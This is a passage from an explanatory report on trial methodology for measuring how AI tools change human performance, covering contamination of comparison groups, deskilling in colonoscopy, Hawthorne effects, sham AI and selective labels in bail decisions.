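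Excluding participants who cheated can bias the comparison, because people who break the rules differ from those who keep them. In Argentina, an estimated 15% of the more educated members of the comparison group cheated, compared with 11% of the less educated. Excluding everyone who cheated would have left a slightly less educated comparison group and made the AI look better. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended exclusion, along with an amnesty after the trial in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. These admissions are more useful for estimating *c* than for deciding whom to exclude.

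Choosing a comparison group because its members are unlikely to use AI can bias the results more than their AI use would. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), researchers watched every programming session to stop participants from using AI on their phones, and they excluded one person whose screen recording showed AI use. But they had also assigned people who rarely or never used AI for programming to the groups without it, so those groups differed from the AI groups before the sessions began.

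In ordinary offices, it may be unclear what counts as using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now expose people to AI whether or not they ask for it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 large firms, where workers in both arms could also have used ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding Copilot to whatever tools people already had. A firm deciding whether to buy licences may want that figure, but it is not the uplift over working without AI.

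### Developers who avoid working without AI

The research organisation METR had to change an experiment because programmers no longer wanted to be in the comparison group. The original version, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), asked experienced developers to list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

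METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. In February, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse.

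In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If she keeps two of those four out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining eight tasks is 22.5%. If she keeps out all four, it is 10%. The submitted tasks are still assigned at random, so the estimate is correct for those tasks, but it understates the average saving across all ten.

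In the raw results, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. This is likely, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. In the first study, they believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more serious problem because it happens after randomisation. If developers abandon the hardest tasks only in the arm without AI, the remaining tasks in that arm are easier, and AI looks less useful even for the work they submitted.

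METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which could persuade more people to accept working without AI. It is also considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit but make the work less realistic. Another option is to assign each developer to one condition throughout. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks they submit, but it would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI and reduce statistical power.

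A hospital could run into the same difficulty. If the radiologists who rely most on an AI refuse to read scans without it, the trial will measure uplift mainly among colleagues who care less about having the AI. Researchers can at least record who declines, which cases they withhold and how much they used the AI beforehand. It also helps to take every eligible case from the hospital's own queue, because staff who are asked to list all their cases before assignment may be able to leave some off.

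### When the comparison group gets worse

Exposing the comparison group to the AI inflates the AI's measured benefit if staff who have grown used to it now work less well without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found signs of such a decline at four centres in Poland (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, centres taking part in a randomised trial introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The date of the procedure determined whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared the same 19 doctors' unaided procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.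 They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

| | Procedures | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A trial that used only the later procedures would compare 25.3% with 22.4% and credit the AI with a gain of 2.9 points. Compared with the doctors' performance before the AI arrived, detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower. Chance could explain either of these smaller differences, but they show how the bias works:

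measured uplift = change from the earlier standard + loss of unaided performance

2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefit for this reason.

The fall in unaided detection has other possible explanations, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic procedures, and the number of these procedures in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382. If those patients were at lower risk, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without becoming less skilled. The patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients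 were at least 60 barely changed the result. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those early results were partly luck. But nobody chose the earlier period because detection was unusually high, so luck doesn't readily explain why the rate fell at all four centres.

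It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention when the AI was off. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI. But by the same reasoning, a rapid loss of skill would be surprising. Less careful searching would explain the fall more easily, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which is when they do most of their searching. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, although these were rare.

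Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 11 fraction problems with or without an AI and then three more without it. Those who had used the AI gave up more readily and did worse on the last three. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that using AI while learning a new programming library left developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. In the Argentine experiment, by contrast, people who had used the assistant did no worse on unaided follow-up questions, and those with less education did slightly better.

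The results may differ because the studies tested different things. The Argentine questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so a good answer from the AI could still help them. The fraction problems were new, so participants had to do the work again from the beginning. None of these experiments shows what happens to professionals after years of use, but they were randomised, so they are better evidence than the Polish study that previous AI use can change unaided performance.

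### What "human-alone" means after AI arrives

Once everyone has worked with AI, "human-alone" can mean staff who have never used the AI, staff who normally use it but don't have it today, or staff who lack the hospital's tool but use whatever else is available. In Poland, the baseline would have been 28.4% under the first definition and 22.4% under the second.

The right comparison group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A hospital considering its first AI should compare it with the way its staff work now. A hospital that already has one and wants to know what would happen during an outage should switch it off for some of its regular users. That comparison also shows the immediate effect of withdrawing the AI permanently, but not the longer-term effect, since staff may recover their old habits. If a regulator wants to know whether care has improved because of AI, a trial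 that starts now can't show this unless some comparable staff have continued to work without it.

A similar problem affects claims about oversight. If years of AI use have weakened people's unaided judgment, they may perform worse with the AI than they once did without it. A trial could still appear to show complementarity, because these people may outperform both the AI alone and their own current unaided performance. Hospitals that record unaided performance before introducing an AI will be able to check for this.

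### Keeping the arms apart

The simplest precaution is to require a personal login to use the AI. The Kenyan trial did this, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access. Logins restrict only the trial's own tool, so trials also need other measures. Paskov and colleagues list restricted laptops, blocked websites and incentives for following the rules. None of these stops a clinician from using her own phone, and blocking useful websites could make the comparison group's working conditions worse than usual.

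Usage logs show who used the AI, which can differ greatly from who had an account. *Impact of an interdisciplinary digital consultation platform on general practitioner referrals* (Sanavro, van der Worp and colleagues, 2025) tested a Dutch service through which general practitioners ask groups of specialists about anonymised cases. The service is not an AI, but its trial faced the same risk that the comparison group would use it. The researchers chose a region where hardly anyone used the service. They later found that 66 of the 262 practitioners had already registered, but the logs showed that only four had been active in the months before the trial.

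The region's 60 practices received access to the service in stages. Locum doctors, who may work at several practices, were told to use it only at those that already had access. In the intention-to-treat analysis, access raised the share of appropriate referrals from 62.9% to 67.3% (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). A second analysis counted practices as having access only once someone there had used the service, and the odds ratio fell to 1.11 (0.96 to 1.28). If the service itself caused the improvement, the effect should be stronger among practices that used it. The difference could be chance, or practices that started using the service may have differed from the rest, so Sanavro and colleagues were right to be reluctant to draw firm conclusions.

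Running a trial where few people already use the AI works well for a specialised tool, but it is harder for public chatbots because few workplaces are now without them. Results from people who are new to AI also may not apply to those who have used it for years.

Physical separation limits what colleagues can pass on. In the teaching trial *Faculty-supervised AI-supported BOPPPS-CBL and performance on a simulated neurological-emergency assessment*, the groups of medical interns learned in separate rooms at different times, and the comparison group did not receive the prompts written for the AI. These arrangements would not stop an intern from using a chatbot at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people affect one another. This can mean assigning whole teams or sites, although such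 clustering reduces precision.

When the same people work both with and without the AI, researchers can add a washout period between the two conditions and exclude the data from it. A few weeks may be enough for someone to stop expecting alerts. But no gap will make a clinician forget what she learned from the AI, and a lost skill may return only with practice. To check whether a washout has worked, researchers can randomly assign some staff to use the AI and then stop, while others work without it throughout. After the gap, both groups work unaided during the same weeks, so any difference between them too large to be chance comes from the earlier use of the AI. This design would also test the Polish finding properly.

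Instead of trying to prevent all contact between the arms, a trial can measure its effects. Researchers first randomly decide what share of the staff at each site will get the AI, and then randomly choose which staff. Here are invented accuracy rates from such a trial:

| Share of clinicians with the AI | Accuracy of those without it | Accuracy of those with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – |
| 25% | 81% | 85% |
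| 75% | 83% | 86% |

At sites where 75% of clinicians have the AI, those with it are three points more accurate than their colleagues without it. Those colleagues are three points more accurate than clinicians at sites without the AI, because they have picked up some of its advice. Accuracy across all clinicians at these sites is 85.25%, which is 5.25 points higher than at sites without the AI. A trial that only compared clinicians within the same site would miss almost half of that gain. If contact with AI users made the others less careful, the figures in the middle column would fall instead of rising.

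Measuring these effects takes many sites, because the most important comparisons are between sites. A group of six hospitals could put only two at each of the three levels, and ordinary differences between hospitals could easily hide the effect. Such a group would learn more by logging its clinicians' use of the AI and asking them confidentially what other AI tools they use.

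## Do people oversee AI differently when they know they are being studied?

Logging what clinicians do and interviewing them about it may change how they work. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after the Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils. According to the story later told in textbooks, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women were responding to the attention.

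The factory's records don't support that story. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) analysed data found in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, which experts had believed destroyed. Output jumped on days when the lighting changed, but the engineers always changed it on a Monday. Output jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because little got done on Saturdays.

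Some weak evidence of an effect remains. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but this difference disappeared when Levitt and List compared days within the same room and month. The women also seemed to respond slightly more to changes in artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to changes in daylight.

### When being watched distorts the comparison

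If being studied raises everyone's accuracy by the same amount, it doesn't bias the measured uplift from the AI. Suppose that in ordinary work people decide 80% of cases correctly alone and 82% with an AI. If being in a trial raises both figures by five percentage points, to 85% and 87%, the uplift is still two points.

However, the two groups may not respond equally to being studied. People deciding alone have to examine every case anyway, but people checking an AI can normally approve its output at a glance, so they have more room to improve when researchers are paying attention. The invented figures below show what happens if being in the trial raises accuracy by one point for people working alone and five points for people working with the AI.

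| | Ordinary work | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Human-alone | 80% | 81% |
| Human-with-AI | 82% | 87% |

The trial reports an uplift of six points, but only two remain once the researchers leave:

measured uplift = ordinary uplift + (gain from being studied with AI − gain from being studied without it)

6 = 2 + (5 − 1)

Estimates of complementarity are even more exposed to this bias. Suppose the AI alone is right in 84% of cases, whether or not it is being studied. People using the AI are right in 87% of cases during the trial but only 82% in ordinary work. Based on the trial, the hospital would adopt human review for a benefit that existed only while people were being studied. This could happen even if being studied affected people equally with and without the AI, because the AI's own accuracy wouldn't change to cancel the effect.

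The bias can also come from the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people who know they have been denied the AI may become discouraged and try less hard, which inflates the measured uplift. They may instead work harder to prove they can do without it, which shrinks the measured uplift.

### How much an observer changes behaviour

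Some of the clearest measurements come from hospitals, where auditors count how often staff clean their hands and electronic dispensers keep counting when no auditor is there. Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, compared dispenser use with and without an observer in an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany. A student told the nurses that she was observing hand hygiene and stayed in the room for two hours. Over 48 such visits, the dispensers recorded 21 uses per hour, compared with 8 per hour during the rest of the same shifts. The workload may have differed between those hours, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Staff knew that the dispensers were always recording, so the observer's presence had a large effect beyond any effect of the electronic recording.

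*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues) found that on two transplant wards in Toronto, an auditor's presence raised the use of hand-hygiene dispensers about 2.5-fold in the nearest room and by less farther away. The increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

Staff don't necessarily get used to observers either. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) studied a German intensive care unit that had combined training with audits for many years. Staff still cleaned their hands more often on mornings when a student was watching, and returned to their usual level as soon as the session ended. They cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions that called for it while the student watched, and Rahe and colleagues estimate that they did so on 53% otherwise. The reported averages, 3.9 disinfections per patient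 per hour with the student watching and 2.6 without, imply a larger drop, to about 47%. A well-known hygiene specialist had regularly recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit, so the observer's standing may matter too.

Some of these gaps may have other causes. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) used sensors and an infrared camera to measure compliance around the clock in two intensive care rooms in São Paulo. The system recorded 70.6% compliance while a physician was observing and 40.3% when no observer was there. But the physicians wore uniforms and didn't announce what they were doing, and they believed the staff never found out. Staff may have behaved better because a doctor was nearby, or the observation visits, which lasted up to 15 minutes a day, may have missed the times when compliance was worst.

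*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ease of compliance among the factors that influence how much being observed changes behavior. Cleaning one's hands more often is easy, and opening the scan behind an AI's recommendation, or waiting longer before approving it, is just as easy. A trial that counts such actions could therefore find far more diligent oversight than the hospital will get after the trial ends. Noticing that the AI is wrong also takes knowledge, which an observer can't supply. The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial knew they were taking part in a study, yet they ignored many of the AI's most serious alerts.

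These studies measure how much observation changes one group's behaviour. They don't show whether it affects people with an AI more than people without one, a difference that would bias a trial of oversight. They also don't provide a standard correction for the effect, which can vary between groups. Hagel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which known observers raised compliance from 79% to 98% in units already doing well, but only from 40% to 47% in units doing badly.

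### Being seen to rely on the AI

An observer can also make people use an AI less, and their work can get worse as a result. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through the online labour market Upwork to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings influenced who would get a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

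When workers' reliance on the AI was visible, they switched answers in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private, and their accuracy was 76.4% rather than 79.1%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing when to follow the AI. They performed worse even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task.

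Their fear of being marked down was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers rate one another. They penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on their future partner's accuracy. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people also used the AI less and performed worse, even though their pay did not depend on what others thought of them.

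Almog's workers in both groups knew that someone would evaluate them, so the experiment isolates the effect of making reliance visible, not the effect of being studied. But many trials of oversight record how much people rely on the AI. If supervisors can see how often each radiologist accepts the AI's answer, the radiologists may reject good advice to look independent. People working without the AI have no reliance to hide, so if Almog's result carried over, the trial would understate the AI's uplift by 2.7 percentage points.

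### The laboratory effect

Radiologists may read the same scans differently in a test than in the clinic. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by Gur and colleagues, compared how nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the clinic with how they read the same mammograms in a later experiment. In both settings, they decided whether each woman should return for further examination. On average, they performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their results there also varied less from one radiologist to another.

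If being studied made people more careful, we would expect the opposite. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. In their own study of ten expert readers in Australia, Soh and colleagues kept the information available in the test and the clinic as similar as possible, except where they deliberately removed earlier mammograms. Overall performance tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic.

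That result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers designed each test set to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed. They could not find enough missed cancers for five of the sets, but overall the readers had found only around half of the test cancers in the clinic. A reader who usually finds well over half would probably score higher on a second reading without being any more careful. The two studies therefore leave it unclear whether a test makes radiologists better or worse, and neither separates the effect of being watched from the effects of everything else that changes in a test.

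A study can also change the share of abnormal cases. Soh and colleagues report that about seven in 1,000 women have a cancer at screening, but 20 of the 200 examinations in their intended test set showed one. A reader who expects one cancer in ten has good reason to be more suspicious of a faint shadow. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers in a laboratory wanted to call back between 18.5% and 34% of women when they had no limit on recalls, whereas the Australian standard for a first screening is 10%. They may have expected unusually many cancers, but they also lacked earlier images and knew that no patient would actually be called back.

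A high rate of abnormal cases can change people's decisions even outside a study, so this influence is not a Hawthorne effect. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes that researchers place in the work stream, can have the same influence if there are too many.

### Novelty and unequal training

Staff may pay extra attention to a new AI because they are curious about it, or because they distrust it and check everything, and both responses can fade while researchers are still watching. The Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they know they are being studied, can end on the day the study does, even if staff have used the AI for a year. In a staged rollout, where hospitals have had the AI for different lengths of time, continuing to collect routine records after the researchers leave can help to distinguish the two effects. A decline in attention that begins at every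 hospital after about four months of use suggests that the novelty is wearing off, whereas a sudden drop at all of them when the study ends suggests that staff were paying more attention because they were being studied.

Unequal training can also distort the comparison. Suppose doctors who receive an AI for chest X-rays first attend a two-hour course on common mistakes in reading X-rays, while the comparison group gets no training. If the first group does better, the course may be the reason. To isolate the AI's effect, the trial can give both groups the medical part of the course and only the AI group the software instructions. A hospital that will always provide the full course with the AI may reasonably want to test the two together, but it should then describe the result as the effect of both.

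### Reducing the effect of the study

Routine records are usually the best source of outcomes, because they don't require an observer beside the person making the decision. The Jena dispensers show that people can behave very differently in front of an observer, even when they know about the electronic log. Almog's experiment shows that records can still change behaviour if someone with power over a worker's career sees them. Researchers should therefore withhold individual override rates from managers during the trial and tell staff this. They could go further and hide the study altogether, but that raises the question of consent.

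Both arms should also have the same contact with the research team. If researchers telephone the AI users every week about the tool, they should telephone the comparison group equally often about its cases. Assessors who don't know which arm a case belongs to can prevent favouritism in scoring, although they can't undo any change in how the staff worked. Researchers also have to remove clues to the arm from what the assessors see, such as sentences a clinician has copied from the AI into her notes.

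Longer trials give novelty time to fade, and reporting the effect month by month shows whether it changes. An average uplift of three or four points could be steady, or could come from an uplift that fell from six points in the first month to one in the sixth. Monthly estimates are less precise. If a six-month trial has equally many independent cases each month, the standard error for one month is about 2.4 times that for the whole trial. Combining the last two or three months is a reasonable compromise if the researchers choose the period in advance. A longer trial may do little to reduce the effect of being observed when auditors keep returning, as the German intensive care unit example suggests.

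A trial can also measure the distortion directly by randomising observation as well as the AI. Some shifts with the AI and some without it would have a visible observer, and routine records would supply the outcomes for all shifts. If the observer adds five points with the AI and one without it, observation inflates the uplift by four points. Estimating this inflation takes about four times as many cases as estimating an uplift of the same size. Staff would know about the study even on shifts without an observer, so the design would measure only the effect of the observer's presence.

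### Sham AI

In most trials, people know whether they have the AI. *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* describes a typical arrangement, in which the AI had its own monitor and the researchers turned it off for the comparison group. The doctors knew which group each patient was in, though the patients didn't. A doctor who knows the AI is on may search more carefully because she wants it to succeed, or less carefully because she trusts it.

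Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, tried to prevent this by randomly assigning patients at a hospital in Sichuan, China, to a colonoscopy with either a real detection system or a fake one. The output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported the alerts. The researchers did not tell the doctors which system was running, and the doctors could not find out by looking at the screen.

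Doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham, an odds ratio of 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). The main analysis left out 24 patients from each arm after randomisation, so it was not intention-to-treat. The result is still good evidence that the alerts helped doctors find adenomas. The doctors didn't know which system they were using, so enthusiasm for the AI can't easily explain the difference.

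The sham trial's result doesn't show that trials without a sham exaggerate the benefit. In an earlier trial by Wang's group, doctors knew whether they had the AI, and they found adenomas in 29.1% of patients with it and 20.3% without it, according to *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening*. That difference was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the sham trial, but chance could easily account for the gap. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that a pooled analysis of 44 trials found detection 1.21 times as high with AI, close to the sham trial's ratio of 1.23. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a trial without a sham at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, which found almost no difference between detection with AI (38.4%) and with conventional colonoscopy (37.7%).

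Even when a sham gives both arms the same expectations, equipment and observer, people may work differently because they are in a study. If the observer in Sichuan made every doctor search more carefully than usual, fewer adenomas remained for the AI to reveal, and the trial may have understated the AI's benefit in ordinary practice. The doctors also received the AI's alerts through the observer, so the trial tested a different setup from one in which doctors see the alerts on their own screens.

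Convincing fake alerts are also hard to design. Doctors may recognise a sham system if its alerts never point to anything useful, and a sham that raises many false alarms could distract them and make the real system look better by comparison.

The hardest problem with using a sham AI to study human oversight is that it changes the comparison group. People who believe an AI is helping them may relax, so those in the sham arm may rely on help that isn't there. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients in ordinary practice, 27% with a sham and 34% with the real system. A trial against the sham would show a gain of seven percentage points, but a hospital that introduced the AI would gain only four. The other three points are the drop in detection when doctors relax, which is part of the effect of working with an AI.

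If the trial added a third arm with neither the AI nor the sham, the difference between the sham and ordinary practice would show how people respond to believing they have an AI. The difference between the real system and the sham would show what the system's alerts contribute. This design is practical for a system that draws boxes around possible growths, but an AI that recommends treatments would need a sham that gives believable medical advice, some of which could be dangerous if a doctor followed it. A safer comparison is to show the other arm a standard checklist at the same point in the consultation. Both groups then have to pause and reconsider, although the doctors will know which kind of help they have.

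## How can decisions be scored when they hide their own outcomes?

When a judge jails someone until trial, nobody sees what that person would have done if released, so researchers cannot count all of the judge's errors. They can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but mistakenly jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble looks like a success in the records. This is called the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases that received one of the possible decisions.

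Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they reject. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles the diagnosis (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). Longer follow-up can help in medicine, because a missed heart attack may still be discovered when the patient returns to hospital, but it can't show how a detained person would have behaved if released.

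### Why the visible errors mislead

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar people, of whom 250 would offend if released.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 500 | 700 |
| Released and offended | 50 (10% of those released) | 100 (14% of those released) |
| Held, but would not have offended | 300 | 150 |
| Total errors | 350 | 250 |

Court records would show only the first two rows, which make the strict judge look better. But he made 100 more errors in total, because he held 150 more people who would have caused no trouble.

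Filling in the missing outcomes requires guesswork. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of people denied bail failed to appear in court, usually because of an extreme event such as escape or death. A model trained on these records as they stand would learn that people like those denied bail almost always appear in court.

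Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling the people who were in jail: keeping their records unchanged, assuming they would all have missed court, leaving them out, giving extra weight to released people who resembled them, and copying outcomes from the most similar released people. The choice changed the models' predictions considerably, sometimes more than switching to a different type of model did. But when they tested one type of model on released people, all five versions scored between 10.6 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The test therefore gave almost no indication of which assumption was right.

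The judge may also have information that the AI lacks. Suppose 100 people have identical criminal records. Sixty have relatives in court who promise to support them, and 10% of these would offend if released. The other 40 have no such support, and half of them would offend. The judge releases only the 60. An AI trained on the records of released people would estimate the risk at 10%, but if all 100 were released, 26 would offend. For decisions like these, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for an algorithm's performance. An exact figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's choice is unrelated to their risk.

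Retraining the model on the cases it accepts doesn't solve this problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which everyone the model accepts has the same outcome, so retraining on those cases alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available.

### The trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to slides by Ben-Michael and colleagues, a clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge (officially a court commissioner) received the score and its recommendation if a particular digit of the case number was even. This method assigns cases as well as a lottery would, as long as nobody chooses a case's number with the score in mind.

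The judge mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A miss in this trial is a signature bond followed by an offence or a missed court date, and a false alarm is needless cash bail. The researchers could count the misses but not the false alarms. Some people given cash bail pay and go home, but how they behave with their own money at stake doesn't show how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

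Comparing total crime in the two arms would not have been enough. A judge who set high bail for everyone might reduce crime, but only by jailing many people who posed no danger.

### How randomisation reveals the change in errors

In each arm, some people would stay out of trouble if they received a signature bond. The judge gives a signature bond to some of them, which is a correct release, and demands cash from the rest, which is needless bail:

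share who would stay out of trouble = correct releases + needless bail

Nobody knows this share, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. If correct releases are more common in one arm, needless bail must therefore be less common there by the same amount:

change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases)

Correct releases are visible, so the change in needless bail can be calculated even though its level is unknown in both arms. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this to calculate the effect of showing the score on the judge's total loss:

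change in loss = change in misses − *w* × change in correct releases

Here *w* is the harm of needless bail relative to that of a miss. The table shows the calculation for an invented court with 1,000 cases in each arm.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Released and offended (misses) | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 590 | +30 |
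| Needless bail | unknown | unknown | −30 |
| Total errors | unknown | unknown | −40 |

Misses fall by one percentage point and needless bail by three, so the total error rate falls by four. Without the AI, the judge demanded bail from 300 people, and anywhere from 30 to all 300 of them might have stayed out of trouble anyway. The number must be at least 30 because it falls by 30 with the AI. The judge's error rate was therefore between 17% and 44% without the AI and between 13% and 40% with it, but the difference is four points wherever the true rates lie.

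Researchers can score each case 1 if the judge released someone who offended, −*w* if the judge released someone who didn't, and 0 if the judge demanded bail. The difference between the two arms' average scores is the change in loss. If both kinds of error count equally (*w* = 1) and each arm has 1,000 cases, the standard error in this example would be about 3.2 points, so chance could explain the four-point improvement. A trial would need about 5,000 cases per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

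### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. If the score affects their behaviour in some other way, the share who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond may differ between the two arms, which would make the subtraction invalid.

In Dane County, the recommendation also covered how closely to supervise people after release, and the prosecution and defence lawyers saw it too, according to a summary of the trial's final report. The method requires that arrested people not react to the score itself. The lawyers' access is compatible with this if their arguments only influenced the judge's bail decision, but a lawyer who mentioned the score in front of the arrested person could have caused a problem. Supervision is a bigger concern because it is meant to change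 how released people behave. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave it out of their analysis.

Suppose that, in the invented court, 140 of the 720 people released with the AI would have offended under ordinary supervision, but the AI led to closer supervision that stopped ten of them. The judge's bail decisions then produced no change in misses and 20 more correct releases, so needless bail fell by two points. The method gives a fall of three points because it correctly counts each prevented offence as an avoided miss, but also wrongly counts it as an avoided case of needless bail. If the AI had led to looser supervision and more offences, the method would have overstated the AI's harm for the same reason.

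The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who saw the score in half the cases could have learned to anticipate it in the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to each person's first arrest during the study, which keeps a person's earlier case from influencing a later one but can't stop the judge from learning. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the estimates might change if the cases with the score were divided differently among several judges.

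The method does not require researchers to know everything the judge knew. The judge had a police affidavit and might hear from a defence lawyer about the person's job and family. If such information is missing from the data, it could bias an ordinary analysis of court records, but it can't bias this one because the judge saw the score in randomly chosen cases.

### Why the AI's own performance can only be bounded

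No arm of the Dane County trial used the score alone to make decisions, so researchers can't do the same subtraction and have to compare the score's recommendations with the judge's decisions case by case.

Cases in which the judge and the AI agree can't favour either one. If the AI recommends cash bail and the judge chooses a signature bond, the person's behaviour shows which was right. But if the AI would have chosen a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, nobody can find out which was right, because that depends on whether the person would have offended on a signature bond.

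Suppose the AI in the invented court would release 700 people. The judge, who sees its advice, releases 660 of them and demands bail from the other 40. The judge also releases 60 people for whom the AI recommended bail, of whom 15 offend and 45 do not. On these 60 cases, the AI would have made 45 errors, 30 more than the judge's 15. On the 40 cases where the judge demanded bail against the AI's advice, the AI could have made anywhere from 40 fewer errors than the judge to 40 more. Over all 1,000 cases, the AI would therefore make between ten fewer and 70 more errors than the judge, so we can't tell from the data which is better.

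If the judge had demanded bail from only ten of the people the AI would release, the AI would have made between 20 and 40 more errors, and the judge would clearly have been better. Each hidden case can move the difference by two errors, so the range is twice as wide as the share of hidden cases. In a trial, researchers can use whichever arm hides less. If a miss and needless bail can have different costs, then:

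width of the range ≤ (1 + *w*) × (share the AI would release − share the AI would release and the judge did release)

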